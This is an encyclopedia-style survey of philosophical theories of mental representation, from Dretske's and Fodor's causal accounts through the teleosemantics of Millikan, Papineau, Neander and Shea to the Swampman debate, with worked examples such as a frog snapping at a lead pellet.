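His main objection would hold even if training had a clear end. Suppose that only dogs caused D during training, and that a fox in poor light causes it a week later. The same fox would presumably have caused D during training if it had turned up then. So the training connected D with dogs *or* foxes in poor light, and the later response is correct. Dretske could hardly dismiss merely possible causes, since he counted them himself. He held that if a planet had both H₂O and Putnam's XYZ, someone who learned "water" only from XYZ would have a concept that covered both liquids.

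Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, but then the teacher's intention to train a response to dogs determines what D means, and the theory explains one mind's content by another's. A parent's correction does not help with the Fido question either, because after training D would count as a false response to the question, even though the person who hears it has made no mistake. Dretske later appealed to the functions that states acquire instead of the learning period.

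### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor accepted that all sorts of things cause D and asked how these causal connections depend on one another, so his alternative does not require a special time or place at which only dogs cause D. A fox can cause D only because dogs do and people mistake the fox for a dog. The connection between foxes and D therefore depends *asymmetrically* on the connection between dogs and D. If dogs did not cause D, foxes would not either, but if people became better at recognising foxes, so that foxes no longer caused D, dogs still would.

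Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions that Fodor gave in 1990. Applied to this example, D means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. Dogs have actually caused some occurrences of D.
3. If things of any other kind actually cause D, their doing so depends asymmetrically on dogs' causing D.
4. Things that are not dogs have actually caused some occurrences of D.

Fodor meant by a "law" a generalisation like those in geology, which hold only if other things are equal. The dependence in the third condition must hold at a single time. Otherwise, if a dog learned to salivate at a bell because the bell came with food, its salivation would meet the condition for meaning food. The fourth condition requires that D can occur in the absence of dogs and still mean "dog". The conditions are meant to be sufficient for meaning, not necessary, so a thought might get its content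 in some other way.

Frequencies no longer matter, so D could mean "dog" even if foxes caused it 95 times in 100. The theory also handles the Fido question better than its rivals, because the question makes people think of dogs only if they have a state that dogs can cause.

Drugs and electrodes are harder for the theory to handle. If an electrode can set off D directly, it would presumably do so whether or not dogs could. The third condition then fails, and the theory does not explain why D means "dog". Since a suitable electrode could probably set off almost any brain state, the theory might explain the meaning of very few of them. Fodor could reply that the condition covers only things that *actually* cause D, and few people have electrodes in their brains. But it would be strange if someone's thoughts of dogs lost this source of their meaning during brain surgery.

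Ned Block raised a similar problem about words. The letters "cow" are just a shape, and people could have used them for trees. In that case trees would cause "cow" and cows would not, so trees' power to cause it does not depend on cows'. Fodor replied that Block had not only broken the connection between cows and "cow" but also added a new one between trees and "cow". The theory requires only that breaking the first connection, with all else equal, would break the others. Mariano answers that independent connections already exist. For example, someone may write "cow" because he remembers a tree with those letters carved into its bark.

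#### The image on the retina

Suppose that dogs cause D through a single type of retinal image. If the image stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing D and the old image would still cause it. So dogs' power to cause D depends asymmetrically on the image's, and D should mean the image.

Fodor replied that there is no such image. According to Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, he argued that with enough background knowledge, almost any glimpse or whiff of a cow can make someone think of cows. The list of possible stimuli is endless, and a simple concept cannot mean an endless list. Adams and Aizawa (1997) objected in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* that even if this argument excludes the images, it does not show that dogs meet Fodor's conditions. If every dog changed its appearance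 tomorrow, the familiar images would still cause D, so their power to cause D does not depend on the dogs' power to cause it. So probably nothing meets the conditions.

#### Water again

Boghossian imagines a liquid, ABC, that is chemically different from water but that people could tell apart from water only inside a black hole, where nobody could survive. Anything that lets water cause thoughts of "water" would let ABC cause them too, so there is no one-way dependence between the two connections.

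If all the ABC is on Pluto, Fodor's second condition excludes it, because it has never caused anyone to think of water. But the condition also excludes unicorns, which have never caused anything, so "unicorn" could not get its meaning this way unless it was built from simpler concepts such as "horse" and "horn". Boghossian can also change the example so that there are traces of ABC in the lakes. The ABC would then have caused some thoughts of "water", and the theory could no longer separate it from H₂O. On Kripke and Putnam's account, "water" would still refer only to H₂O, and the ABC would be an impurity, like fool's gold among samples of gold.

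#### Why the dependence holds

In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam asks whether the dependence is asymmetric. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". The most likely way for this to stop is for the word to refer to something else, and then real soldiers would not cause its use either. Fodor could imagine people who always see through the pretence, but that is a much more distant possibility.

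Putnam's example points to a deeper problem. To say what would happen if cats did not cause the word "cat", we need to know what sort of situation to imagine, and the natural one is that "cat" refers to something else. That answer relies on reference, which the theory was supposed to explain. The same is true of foxes and D. The obvious reason to believe that foxes cause D only because dogs do is that D means "dog" and people sometimes mistake a fox for a dog. Fodor could insist that the dependence is a fact that needs no explanation. But without some other reason to believe in it, the theory seems to describe an effect of D's meaning "dog" rather than what gives D that meaning.

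### What a state tracks best

Other theorists returned to probabilities and dropped the requirement of certainty. In 1999 the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed that a simple mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members are most effective at causing it, measured by the proportion of the person's encounters with them that cause the term. If one kind causes the term in four of six encounters and another causes it in three of three, the term refers to the second kind, even though the first caused it more times.

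This gives a good answer to the disjunction problem. On the figures above, dogs cause D on 95 of 190 occasions, a rate of 50 per cent, and foxes on 5 of 50, or 10 per cent. Dogs and foxes together cause it on 100 of 240, or about 42 per cent. The combined rate is an average, so a disjunction can never have a higher rate than its highest member. Narrower categories could still be a problem, since dogs in good light probably cause D more often than dogs in general. Rupert excludes these because "dog in good light" is not a natural kind.

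Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) likewise proposes that a concept represents whatever is most likely to have caused it, even when something else did. Artiga and Sebastián state Usher's two conditions in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. A mental state D represents dogs if dogs make D more likely than anything else does, and D makes the presence of a dog more likely than any other representation does. The second condition explains why a state that responds to all mammals does not represent dogs, even if dogs trigger it most reliably. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argued that such a theory can explain misrepresentation without appealing to functions.

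Rupert's theory still has trouble with the old test cases. A small child may have heard "What animal goes oink?" many times and seldom seen a pig, so the question may cause thoughts of pigs more reliably than pigs do. The theory could then imply that those thoughts are about the question. The retinal image is a worse problem. Whenever a dog causes D by sight, a retinal image does too, and the image can also occur without a dog. Artiga and Sebastián make the same point about a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity will usually match activity earlier in the visual system more closely than it matches the presence of faces, but neuroscientists take it to represent faces. Rupert can deny that images are natural kinds, but they may still qualify, because he counts as natural any kind that is useful to a science that doesn't itself deal in content.

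Artiga and Sebastián also describe a predator that avoids honeybees. Drone flies are harmless insects that evolved to look like bees. Suppose a bee and a drone fly each have a 60 per cent chance of setting off the predator's alarm state, and 60 per cent of these insects are flies. Flies then cause 60 per cent of the alarms. On Usher's theory, the state does not represent bees, because bees do not set it off more reliably than flies do. But the predator keeps away because bees sting, and this behaviour would make no sense if the state represented harmless food.

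They object that on such theories one could change what a frog's state means just by killing some bees. The objection seems only partly fair, because the rate at which bees set off the alarm does not depend on how many bees there are. But the equal rates are enough to make their case. If bees evolved to look a little different from the flies that copy them, the flies might even become the better cause.

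On a weaker theory, a belief's content can be anything the belief is positively correlated with. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that this allows for error, because D can be positively correlated with dogs and still sometimes occur without one. But D is also positively correlated with the presence of a dog or a fox, so correlation does not determine which of these is D's content. They also identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead an organism to have a belief about one thing rather than about a disjunction.

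### States that are never right

The predator's alarm is at least sometimes correct, but Angela Mendelovici argues that a state could misrepresent things in the same way every time. Suppose there are no colours in the world, as some philosophers believe, only surfaces that reflect light differently. Certain surfaces would still reliably cause experiences of red, but those experiences would always be wrong. None of the theories above can easily allow this, because each takes the content of a state to be something that causes it or would cause it.

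Mendelovici's argument requires only that such a state be possible. Someone might think of weight as a property that a rock has wherever it is, and conclude that a rock that is hard to lift on Earth would be just as hard to lift on the Moon. Saying that this person represented the rock as heavy in itself helps explain the mistake, even though nothing has ever been heavy in that sense. A causal theorist could answer that this concept of weight is built from simpler concepts that do have causes, as the concept of a unicorn may be. That reply seems plausible for weight, but less so for red, because the concept of red does not appear to have parts. Mendelovici adds that a theory of content should not force anyone to believe that colours exist.

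Artiga and Sebastián add that information cannot explain why a state represents anything at all, because everything with causes and effects carries information about some of them. Even the temperature of a rock carries information about whether the sun has been shining on it.

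## Selected functions and what a representation is for

A fuel gauge is there to keep track of the fuel, whereas a rock that gets warm in the sun isn't warm in order to keep track of the sun. The gauge, like Dretske's doorbell, gets its purpose from people. Teleosemantics starts from the idea that parts of animals have purposes too, and that these come from natural selection or learning, not from anyone's intentions. If so, these purposes might explain how a state of an animal's brain can be wrong. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces the approach to works that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published in the mid-1980s.

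### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise that is useful to doctors, but pumping is what the heart is for. Most teleosemantic theorists explain the difference by looking at history. The philosopher Karen Neander proposed in 1991, in a definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the function of a part of an organism is to do what earlier parts of its type did, if doing so met two conditions. It must have contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives), and it must have caused natural selection to favour the genes behind that part. Pumping is the heart's *selected function* because it met both conditions in ancestral hearts, while making a noise met neither.

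A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. If its function were only what it does now, it could not count as failing. Even when most things of a kind fail to perform a function, they can still have it. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau points out, but their function is still to fertilise eggs.

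A thing can be there because of what it does without that being its function. Larry Wright proposed roughly the opposite in the 1970s, but he later accepted a counterexample, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. A man grabs an electrified pole, and the current stops him from letting go. He is still gripping the pole because his grip lets the current flow through him, so on Wright's formula, the function of his grip would be to let the current through. Neander and Millikan avoid this result by requiring a history of selection. Many theorists add that the selection must be recent, since an emu's wings are no longer for flying.

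The definition may look circular, because we seem to need to know an organ's function to tell that it is a heart. Defenders reply that we can identify a heart by its descent. We trace the line of inherited organs it belongs to, then ask what selection favoured in the recent part of that line.

### The bacteria and the bar magnet

Dretske added functions to his theory in 1986. On the revised account, a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, or, in his word, *indicating* it. This allows for error, because a state can fail to carry the information it has the function of carrying.

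Dretske tested this on marine bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain *magnetosomes*, tiny magnets that align the bacteria with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down, into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be an example.

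But he saw another way to describe the case. The magnetosomes failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection could not have favoured indicating the sediment without also favouring indicating the field, because the bacteria find the sediment only by following the field.

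This is the *problem of distal content*, which already arose for people in the case of the retinal image. Someone who sees a chair across the room can track it only by tracking the light from it, yet her perception is about the chair, which is why she walks over and sits on it. Giving the bacteria a second way to find the sediment would not solve the problem, because if they could also find it by sensing dim light, their internal state might just indicate *magnetic north or dim light*.

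Dretske replied that a state has a definite distal content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Someone who knows dogs by sight can learn to recognise them by their bark or their tracks, so no fixed list of sounds and images would stay complete, though what the person detects is still dogs. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. At any given moment the person has learned only so many ways to detect a dog, so there is a complete list for that moment. Innate states are also a problem for this reply, as they were for his appeal to a learning period. Dretske later appeared to drop learning as a general requirement, which left him without an explanation of how innate states could be about distant things.

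### Beavers and bees

Millikan turned from what brings a state about to how the animal uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The beaver that makes the splash is the *producer* of the signal, and the beavers that dive are its *consumers*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her theory, natural selection or learning must have shaped the two to cooperate. We can then work out what the splash means in four steps:

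1. Find out what the consumers' response did in the past that helped them survive and reproduce. Diving saved beavers from predators.
2. Ask what explains those successes. Diving saved the beavers because there was danger close by when they heard the splash.
3. State this as a rule that pairs signals with conditions in the world. A splash at a certain place and time goes with danger at that place and time.
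4. Apply the rule to the splash in question. Its content is the condition that the rule pairs with it, whether or not that condition holds.

Millikan calls the conditions that explain past successes *Normal*, with a capital N to show that she doesn't mean "usual". Danger is a Normal condition for diving even if most splashes are false alarms. This gives her an advantage over Dretske, because a splash can mean danger without ever having made danger certain, so she doesn't need his channel conditions.

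The rule for honeybees is more complicated. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that includes a *waggle run*, and other bees follow the dance and fly out to look for the nectar. The direction of the run corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and its length to the distance. If the nectar is somewhere else, the dance is false and the bees waste their flight. The rule also gives content to a dance that no bee has performed before, as long as its run has a direction and a length.

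The same procedure can be applied inside one animal, with a sensory system as producer and a motor system as consumer. It promises to solve the problem of distal content, since light and retinal images never fed an animal hunting for food. DeLancey's lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* apply this to Dretske's bacteria. The bacteria benefited from getting away from oxygen, so their magnetosomes represent the way out of oxygen rather than the way north, and the bar magnet did cause an error.

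Diving also required water and gravity, but a splash doesn't mean that there is gravity. Several of Millikan's interpreters explain this by counting only conditions specific to the signal, which rules out gravity because it is there whether or not a beaver splashes.

### Papineau on the job of a signal

Papineau's theory is similar. Suppose that a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end E, and that it responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that would ensure that B achieves E.

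Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. The eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the right thing to do when there is an eagle. Papineau asks us to imagine that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. This would make sense, because a false alarm only makes a monkey look up needlessly, whereas a missed eagle may kill it. But the call would still have spread only because of the occasions when there was an eagle. So the disjunction problem does not arise in its usual form, because Papineau doesn't start with everything that causes the call and then try to exclude the clouds.

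A state could therefore be wrong nearly all the time, but it could not easily have been wrong every time, because some past successes must have depended on its being right. Mendelovici, by contrast, thinks experiences of colour may be wrong every time.

Animals also succeed by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its false belief that there was water in the stream led it to a drink. Papineau replies that the belief did not perform its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

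He uses an idea from Neander to identify a state's own function. The heart has the functions of pumping blood, getting oxygen round the body and keeping the animal alive. If the lungs fail and no oxygen circulates, the heart may still be doing its job, because pumping is its *specific function*, its most immediate contribution to the larger system. Similarly, the specific function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it. A belief represents whatever condition would ensure that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them. If hunger and a certain belief send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

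One problem is that nobody acts on a single belief. Someone who goes to the fridge, for example, also has beliefs about where it is and whether she can open it. Papineau proposes to find the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, and then to compare sets that have a belief in common. But an action may fail even if every belief in the set is true, because of something the person has no beliefs about, and it is unclear how to change the theory to allow for this.

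Some false beliefs might be useful because they are false. Suppose people tend to overrate their own social standing, and this keeps them enterprising. Papineau argues that such a belief has two functions, to encourage people and to guide what they do, and that only the second determines its content. This seems reasonable, because someone who enters a popularity contest to win the prize will be disappointed if she isn't popular.

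### Neander and the toad's eye

Neander thought the content of perception depends on what the senses respond to. Suppose natural selection favoured a visual system partly because it went into a certain state when something red was in front of it. The system then has the function of going into that state in response to red, and the state represents red. But selection can favour only sensitivities that some ancestors had, so no visual system has the function of responding to something that has never affected it.

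Neander based much of her case on research on toads. The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of card past toads and found that they treated a strip as prey when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored it when it moved crosswise. Certain cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, respond in much the same pattern. Scientists explain how a toad picks out prey in terms of its sensitivity to size, shape and movement. Nothing in its visual system detects whether an object is nutritious. Neander argued that a theory of content for this science should therefore take the cells to represent the visible features rather than food.

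Neander's theory leaves room for error, though less than Millikan's does. Frogs and toads with damage to the thalamus, another part of the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. On Neander's theory, these animals misrepresent large objects as small ones of the right kind.

The toad's visual system also responds to the light that reaches its eye, so she had to explain why it represents the object and not the light. She answered that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This is a one-way dependence, like Fodor's, but it concerns why selection favoured a response, not what would happen if a causal connection were broken. Some critics doubt that this answer fits with her basic idea. Others point out that the visual system judges distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not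 effects of it, and it is hard to see how her theory could apply to those judgments.

### Shea's task functions

Millikan's and Papineau's theories both require a producer and a consumer of representations, which are easier to identify in a colony of beavers than in a brain. Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that in a large network of neurons, we could describe the firing of almost any neuron as a signal, as the receiving of one or as the sending of another. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, replies that neuroscientists already investigate which parts of the brain send signals to which others. For example, they have debated whether the occipital face area detects faces and passes the result to the fusiform face area, or whether the fusiform area does the first rough sorting. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that something is a face,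 which counts against the first hypothesis. So the division between producer and consumer is not arbitrary in this case, although Artiga accepts that feedback loops and multiple connections make the simple model hard to extend to the rest of the brain.

Shea's theory doesn't require the division. He begins with what a whole system achieves, and calls an outcome a *task function* if it is robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system can bring it about across a range of inputs and circumstances. It is stabilised if natural selection or learning has kept the system producing it, or if producing it has helped the organism survive. If a rat can reach food from many starting points, and has learned to do so because it gets fed, then reaching food is a task function.

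The system's internal states must also stand in relations to the world that help explain how it succeeds. These *exploitable relations* determine what the states represent. Often a state carries information about something, as when the firing of a cell in a rat's brain tracks where the rat is. The relation can also be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things outside.

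These conditions are quite easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light produces a robust outcome to a small degree, though one that responds only to temperature does not. Shea's theory seems to imply that many plants and bacteria have representations, and Millikan's arguably implies that every living thing does. Tyler Burge objects that attributing representations to plants explains nothing about them that biology doesn't already explain without mentioning representation. Some teleosemantic theorists accept the implication and argue that describing these organisms as having representations is useful. Peter Schulte adds the condition, taken from Burge's own work, that a sensory system must be able to register something as constant while its effect on the senses changes, as when we see that a person walking away is not shrinking. Such a condition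 could exclude plants without changing what the theory says about the contents of animals' states.

### What the frog's signal means

Philosophers have tested all of these theories on the example of a frog. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, gives a simplified account of how the frog's ancestors fed successfully. A dark speck crossed an ancestor's field of vision and cast an image on its retina, which produced a certain state in its nervous system. This state made the ancestor turn its head and shoot out its tongue, which caught the speck. The speck was an insect, and the ancestor digested it and lived to reproduce. Now someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog of the same species, and the frog snaps at it. Has the frog's internal signal misrepresented the pellet?

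| Theory | What the signal means | When the frog snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | No definite answer, since the frog has one fixed way of detecting prey | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food here, now | The signal is wrong |
| Papineau | A flying insect in that direction | The signal is wrong |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | The signal is right |
| Shea | Probably an insect or food, since his theory also looks to what makes behaviour succeed | The signal is probably wrong |

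Fodor argued that functions could not settle what a frog represents when it snaps at a fly. Suppose that in the frog's pond, all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things. Then we can say either that selection favoured snapping at flies or that it favoured snapping at small, dark, moving things. Millikan and Neander can both answer him, but their answers conflict. Millikan can say that only the food explains why snapping helped frogs to survive, and Neander can say that only the visible features ever affected the frog's eyes.

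Both seem reasonable because natural selection favours whole chains of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes that evolved a new form of haemoglobin, which took up more oxygen. This let them climb to higher ground with richer pasture, so they became healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all of these effects. In the same way, selection favoured the frog's signal because it responded to dark specks and thereby got the frog fed.

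Papineau uses specific functions to choose which link in the causal chain the frog's signal represents. The signal belongs to the prey-catching system, whose specific function is to catch insects. If the frog fails to swallow or digest the insect, some other part has failed. So the signal means "flying insect" rather than "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients". Papineau earlier held that there was no fact of the matter, because the signal seemed to belong equally to the larger systems for swallowing and digesting. He now thinks that the signal enters the explanation only when we analyze the prey-catching system into its parts.

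A supporter of Neander could extend the same reasoning to argue that the prey-catching system doesn't fail when a frog catches a lead pellet, because it has detected and caught a small, dark, moving thing. Papineau would reply that a frog gains nothing by catching pellets. But it also gains nothing by catching insects it can't digest, and he doesn't count those catches as failures of the prey-catching system.

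Others have tried to combine the answers. Nicholas Agar proposes that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez proposes that it means something like "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why the other properties usually go together. On either proposal, the signal misrepresents the pellet.

Bergman thinks we should stop looking for a single answer. The signal is correct if the present occasion resembles the past successes, but one occasion can resemble another in some respects and not in others. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is correct if it means that a speck is passing and incorrect if it means that an insect is. The signal can fail to meet the standard set by either content, each content helps to make sense of the frog's behaviour, and each is more likely to be true when the signal occurs. Accepting both contents conflicts with our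 normal view that a representation is simply true or false, and Bergman suggests that being correct may not be the same as being true.

Bergman also has to exclude some strange candidates. Suppose that after some future date, a researcher gives the frog food whenever it catches a pellet. Then past successes all fit the description "an insect before that date or a pellet after it". He rules this out by requiring the resemblance to be natural, an assumption he thinks philosophers need on many other topics anyway.

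The best response to the frog case seems to be to accept that the signal has several contents, since the frog uses it for only one thing and nothing else the frog does favours "insect" over "speck". The same indeterminacy in people's thoughts about dogs would be much more worrying. Dennett thinks that there may be no further fact about what any state is for. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, replies that the indeterminacy is local, and that most natural purposes and most contents are definite within fairly close limits.

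### The crow and the red sunrise

If the conditions for success determine what a signal means, its meaning may include too much. A frog may die if it eats an infected fly or snaps at a fly while a crow is nearby. When the frog's ancestors benefited from a meal, the fly was not infected and no crow ate them. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which is absurd.

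Millikan answered that the signal could mean this only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing it exactly when the fly is healthy and there are no crows. The light reaching the eye would then have to carry that information, and she argued that it doesn't. This reply may not be enough, because the light carries information about food only in that dark specks in the pond are usually food. If they are usually healthy food with no crow nearby, the light carries that information too in the same way. Neander's own theory avoids the difficulty, because the system that detects prey has never been sensitive to infection or to the absence of crows.

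Paul Pietroski objects that the content can also include too little of what the animal perceives. He imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. The snorf don't hunt on the hills, so these kimu survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, because only the absence of snorf explains why the mutation spread. Pietroski finds this incredible, since living kimu may never have seen a snorf, might not recognise one, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

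Millikan accepts that the state means "fewer snorf this way". She argues that a state need not represent what triggers it. For example, a tortoise can represent food in a certain direction, even though nobody can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red is. This argument seems weak, since plenty of people climb hills to see the sunrise.

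Papineau has a better reply. When we imagine the kimu looking at a sunrise, we tend to give them eyes like ours, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If they used the state in all these ways, the condition that would make all of the behaviour succeed might well be that something is red. But in Pietroski's story, the state only takes the kimu away from snorf, so it is less strange that it should represent safety. The reply also explains why human perception has more definite contents than the frog's signal, since we use what we see for many purposes.

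It does not fully answer the scientific version of the objection. Theories of vision normally assume that an animal represents the surface features of things before it represents anything that depends on them, such as whether they are safe to eat. On Millikan's theory, a simple animal might represent only food or safety. On Neander's theory, the kimu represent red, so they are not mistaken about the flag.

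### Thoughts that evolution could not have selected

Natural selection cannot have favoured John's desire to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, because none of his ancestors had that desire. Nor can it have favoured thoughts about carburettors. Thoughts about tomorrow are difficult for Neander's approach in particular, because tomorrow has never caused anything. However, she meant her theory to cover only perception. Quarks have affected everyone's ancestors, but they are everywhere, so responding to them could not have given some creatures an advantage over others.

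Most teleosemantic theorists reply that evolution is not the only kind of selection. If an animal gets a reward for doing something and therefore keeps doing it, learning has selected the behaviour and the states that guide it. Some would say the same about the spread of ideas through a culture, or about how a growing brain keeps some connections and loses others. Training an artificial neural network may be another example.

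Millikan adds that a new thing can have a *derived* function, which it gets from whatever produced it. An octopus may take on a pattern that no octopus has ever had before. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that makes these patterns because the patterns hid octopuses, so this pattern has the function of hiding this octopus against this stretch of seabed. Similarly, natural selection may have given people a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When that mechanism produces a state in response to a new neighbour, the state has the function of recognising that neighbour, even though no one's ancestors ever met them. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* explains that a mechanism sometimes works in conditions that are not normal for it, and that what it produces may then be unable to perform its derived function.

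John's desire probably needs a different explanation. Papineau could say that once some basic beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts that make them up. John can then combine his concepts of burying, trees and phones into a desire that nobody has had before. This doesn't explain how he got the concept of a phone, or how anyone got the concept of a quark. No teleosemantic theory yet explains this in detail, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rival theories don't either. People learn about quarks mostly from what others say and write, so part of the answer may be that they borrow the reference of the word, as Putnam did with "elm".

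Each of these replies depends on a history of selection, even if only the history of the mechanism that produced the new thought. A creature with no such history would have no selected functions and so, on these theories, no thoughts about anything, even if it were physically identical to a living person.

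## Whether reference depends on history

The best-known creature without a history is Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. The copy leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell that it isn't him.

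Davidson used Swampman to illustrate a theory that relies on history, though philosophers now usually treat him as a problem for such theories. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, having never met them, or mean anything by "house", having never learned the word. He held that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on the circumstances in which we learned the words and used them. He didn't think this history had to include natural selection, and he didn't deny that something made by accident could think. Swampman would just need time to build up a history of dealings with things.

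### The argument against selected functions

Critics of teleosemantics drew the opposite lesson:

1. If content depends on selected functions, a creature with no history of selection or learning cannot think about anything.
2. When Swampman first appears, he has no such history.
3. But he is physically identical to Davidson, so he can already think about things.
4. So content does not depend on selected functions.

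The third premise is less obvious than it looks. Davidson's counterpart on Putnam's Twin Earth would also be identical to Swampman (ignoring the water in their bodies), so Swampman's physical makeup cannot determine whether his word "water" refers to H₂O or to XYZ. His word "Gödel" also has no chain of use connecting it to Gödel. The premise is most plausible for simpler thoughts, such as that the ground is wet.

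Millikan and Neander reject the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander thinks it comes from a habit of thought. Anything in nature as intricate as an eye is the result of selection, so we assume that whatever looks designed has a function, even in an imaginary case where it doesn't. Millikan argues, as Richmond explains in *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025), that scientists sort things into kinds whose members are alike for a reason. Animals that represent things are alike because they have similar evolutionary histories, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. So on her view he has no representations, just as he isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*.

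This reply has an ugly consequence, which Papineau describes in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople, since on his theory they had no plans or relationships. Papineau answered that they might still be conscious, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people eat cows even though they think cows are conscious too.

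Papineau therefore accepted that Swampman has thoughts and rejected the first premise instead. We ordinarily recognise beliefs by what they do, such as guiding action. He argued that teleosemantics is the claim that, in the actual world, the states that do this are products of selection. Similarly, chemists found that the liquid in our rivers is H₂O, and it is no evidence against them that a thirsty traveller on another planet would happily drink XYZ. Imaginary Swamppeople therefore don't count against the theory, though it would be false if there were many actual ones.

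Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, gives a version of the argument that relies only on real organisms. Peter Schulte's deeper objection is that even if every actual belief has a history of selection, it doesn't follow that being a belief consists in having one. Water is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Being H₂O is a better candidate because it explains how water behaves. A belief's history doesn't seem to explain how the belief guides action now, because Swampman's states would guide him in the same way.

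Papineau has since answered that history instead explains why the same group of features occurs together in the perception and thought of so many unrelated animals. He thinks this makes selection part of what representation is, and he now accepts that Swampman would represent nothing. This answers Schulte but raises Sundt-Ohlsen's question again.

A third reply is that Swampman's states would soon acquire content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that Shea accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content. His states would acquire it as he learned from feedback and some of his ways of acting became established because they worked. This makes the theory's verdict much less strange, but the argument was about the moment when he appears, and as Richmond says, we can study him before his states acquire content.

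Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either laboratory which one it has. Each laboratory tries to explain how its subject remembers things and finds his way around. It is hard to see how the second laboratory would do any worse. If it would do as well, the success of explanations that mention representations doesn't depend on the subject's history. Richmond compares this to disabling part of an animal's brain and finding that the animal performs a task as well as before, which suggests that the task didn't require that part. The argument doesn't assume that Swampman has representations, so Millikan's point about kinds doesn't answer it.

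The experiment seems to show that we can explain how a brain controls behaviour without knowing where the brain came from. It is less clear whether it shows what gives the brain's signals their content. Suppose the second laboratory receives a Swampfrog and decides that a signal in its brain means "insect" rather than "dark speck". If the scientists decide this because frogs evolved to eat insects, they are relying on a history that this frog doesn't have. Richmond could reply that they need to know only that insects would nourish it, but then he needs a theory in which present facts like this one determine content.

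### A sum written in gas

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski holds that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically optimised* if some process, such as natural selection or learning, shaped it for a purpose. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict a lot about it by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its origin. We can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that she wants to win, and many of Swampman's thoughts by assuming that they match the world. His first thoughts are therefore structurally but not historically optimised.

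But the same is true of some clouds of gas. Atoms drifting through space form so many arrangements that somewhere, for a moment, they probably spell out "1+1=2". If structure is enough, even this accidental pattern has the meaning that one plus one is two. Someone might answer that expecting gas to contain messages leads to bad predictions. Demski replies that it leads to very good predictions about this patch of gas at this moment, and that if we judge Swampman as an individual, we should probably do the same for the patch.

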